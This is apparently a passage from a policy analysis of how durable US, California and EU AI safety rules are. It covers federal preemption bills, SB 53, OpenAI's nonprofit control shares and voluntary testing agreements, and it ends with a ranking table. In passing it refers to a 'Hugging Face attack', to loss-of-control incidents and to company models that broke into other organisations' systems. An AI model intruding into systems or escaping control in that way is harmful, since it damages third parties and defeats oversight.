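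### What Congress might put in their place

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

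The two representatives' FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

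The federal duties that would replace them are stricter in several ways. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident, as summarised, includes any loss of control, while SB 53 covers loss of control only if someone is hurt. The bill's definition might therefore have covered the Hugging Face attack. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

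An overruled safety team would be better off with these rules than with SB 53 if the commerce secretary were willing to use them. The secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers and decide on emergency orders, so one unsympathetic administration could weaken much of the system. State attorneys general could still sue for some of the penalties if they opted in.

On 19 November, Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A company could still argue in court that a state law is less protective. It could point out, for instance, that California allows 15 days to report an incident.

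LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then take over the House. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or a congressional override of his veto, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation. As of early December, SB 53 remains in force, and no federal statute preempts it.

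A preemption law would be easy to notice, but its starting date would need attention. The July bill gave the new federal office 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If preemption began when the president signed the bill, developers might go months without detailed state or federal rules. A joint request to pause a court case, like the one in Colorado, can be an early sign that a state is preparing to back down.

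### The case for one national rule

The tech industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on frontier safety, because it covers state AI laws of every kind. When CCIA published it in November 2025, SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws that a governor had signed.

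Developers could face conflicting duties if many more states legislate. For now, the three frontier laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can usually satisfy all three by meeting the strictest deadline, though it still has to track three sets of forms and amendments.

The interstate argument is better. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. A catastrophe would also cross state lines, and the federal government has classified knowledge about weapons that no state has. Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road" for developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

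Bonta's office replies that states are often the first to receive consumer complaints and can respond quickly to new technology. This is persuasive for chatbots that harm children, but consumers rarely see the results of a bioweapons test. The states' stronger argument is that the proposed 2025 moratorium would have removed their laws for ten years without a federal safety standard to replace them. A national rule with real duties would be worth some loss of state power, but banning state rules without one would leave safety staff with less support than they have now.

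### OpenAI's share listing and the Class N shares

OpenAI's restructuring agreements could be weakened in a different way, because the company can change who controls it without action by Congress or a court. It submitted confidential listing papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Not For Private Gain cites reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

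Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which depends on its Class N shares. The California memorandum treats the possible steps very differently:

| Step | Does the nonprofit have to approve it? | Does California get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC lists shares that carry no vote on directors | Not for that reason alone | No |
| The PBC lets new shareholders vote for directors | Yes | Yes, if this removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint them |
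| The PBC changes its mission while the nonprofit holds Class N | Yes | Yes |
| The nonprofit gives up its Class N shares | Its board decides | The memorandum does not name this step |
| The PBC changes its mission afterwards | The approval right has lapsed | Probably not, because notice is due before the nonprofit consents |

If the nonprofit gave up its shares first, the PBC could then make changes without the approval and notice they would previously have required. The California Attorney General could argue that the surrender was itself a change of control, or that it undermined the agreement, but perhaps only after the fact. The Delaware Department of Justice has described its own condition more broadly, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That wording fits a surrender better, but according to Not For Private Gain, the actual clause lists much the same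 events as California's.

The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they would need a good reason to give up control. New investors might give them a financial reason by offering to pay more for shares if the company had ordinary governance. Nine of the 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, where their job includes considering its ability to raise money.

Dilution is a smaller problem. Assume that the nonprofit still holds 26% of the votes, and that removing a PBC director takes two-thirds of them:

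66.7 ÷ 74 = 90% of the other shareholders' votes

If OpenAI then sold enough new shares to make up 10% of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would fall to 23.4%:

66.7 ÷ 76.6 = 87% of the other shareholders' votes

Shareholders would still find it very hard to remove a director without the nonprofit's agreement. They could more easily pressure the company by selling shares if the SSC delayed a model.

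A listing would also make the arrangement easier for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI would have to publish its charter and describe the rights of each class of shares before it marketed the offering, and listed US companies must report changes of control within days. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right might also become public, if OpenAI had to file it as a material contract. It would be a warning sign if the prospectus were vague about whether the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights survive the listing.

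The memorandum stays in force when the attorney general changes, because Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California. But a successor could agree with the nonprofit to end it, and the text doesn't require them to announce this. A successor could also keep the memorandum but attend the quarterly meetings, ask few questions and never go to court. Outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from quiet, effective supervision, because nothing about the meetings is public. Outsiders could ask the attorney general's office whether the meetings still take place and whether it has used its right to hire experts.

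### Leaving a voluntary arrangement

Companies can leave the voluntary instruments far more easily, though leaving sometimes has drawbacks. A company that abandons the EU code still has to obey the AI Act, as Meta does now, and loses the credit that the Commission can give signatories when it sets a fine.

No such law backs the testing agreements with CAISI, and the government has already renegotiated the first ones. An observer could check whether the system card for each new model still describes a pre-release government test. Several omissions in a row would strongly suggest that this backstop had weakened, though a single one might have an innocent explanation.

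OpenAI can end Transluce's and Apollo Research's access by not renewing it, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's. Transluce has the right to publish the requests that OpenAI turned down, so outsiders could at least see if that relationship was deteriorating. They would be less likely to notice if a participant left the federal review framework, because the list of participants is secret.

### Whether the authorities can use their powers

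Bonta's office enforces SB 53, receives reports from whistleblowers, supervises OpenAI's restructuring and is suing the company over the Hugging Face attack. If the office runs short of lawyers or technical experts, all these backstops weaken at once. It has to hire experts from its own budget to find out whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI can afford many more of them.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has at least one specialist on staff, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* at Oxford. But the office competes with AI companies for such people. Ziosi and colleagues list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a co-writer of the report and Dean Ball as an adviser; Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Ball is at OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* identifies the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages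 these risks for years.

The AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, while the EU code's drafters wanted 100 in its safety unit. CAISI has shown that it can test models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary can change its priorities, as Lutnick did in 2025.

Staff shortages are easy to miss from outside because it is hard to tell whether a regulator lacks staff or is choosing to wait. California's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. If they contain almost nothing after a year in which several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, the most likely explanations are that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that the office is not checking. If regulators in Brussels have not formally evaluated any model by late 2027, that would be a similar sign.

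### Which instruments are hardest to undo

This ranking concerns durability only, so a weak instrument can rank high if few people are able to remove it.

| Place | Instrument | What it would take to undo it | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU AI Act and the AI Office's powers | A new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states | The 2026 amendments delayed other rules but left these powers alone |
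| 2 | State laws on frontier AI | Repeal in each state, an act of Congress or a court ruling | Every federal attempt up to December 2026 has failed to remove them |
| 3 | OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Consent of the nonprofit and an attorney general, or surrender of the Class N shares | OpenAI cannot cancel them alone, but a small board can give up the control they protect |
| 4 | EU code of practice | One company's decision | The AI Act still applies to a company that leaves |
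| 5 | Testing agreements with CAISI | Apparently a decision by the company or the government | They have survived a change of administration, but no law requires them |
| 6 | Evaluators inside companies | A company's decision or an end date | The arrangements are only months old, and some are already due to expire |
| 7 | Federal review before release | A decision by the president | The president created it by order and can change it the same way |

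Government intervention ranks last because a safety team cannot plan around a power that can appear and disappear within weeks. Companies cannot easily ignore a government that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but the commerce secretary lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

Second and third place are closer than the table suggests. One act of Congress could override all three state laws, while none of the federal proposals described here targets OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. The state laws still rank higher because removing them takes either a public process involving hundreds of legislators or a judge's published ruling, whereas 11 directors could decide in a private meeting to give up the Class N shares.

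If Congress overrode SB 53, California would keep some older legal protections. The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, which should include the unfair competition and public nuisance laws Bonta sued under. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would still protect employees who report violations of federal law, including the new federal safety rules.
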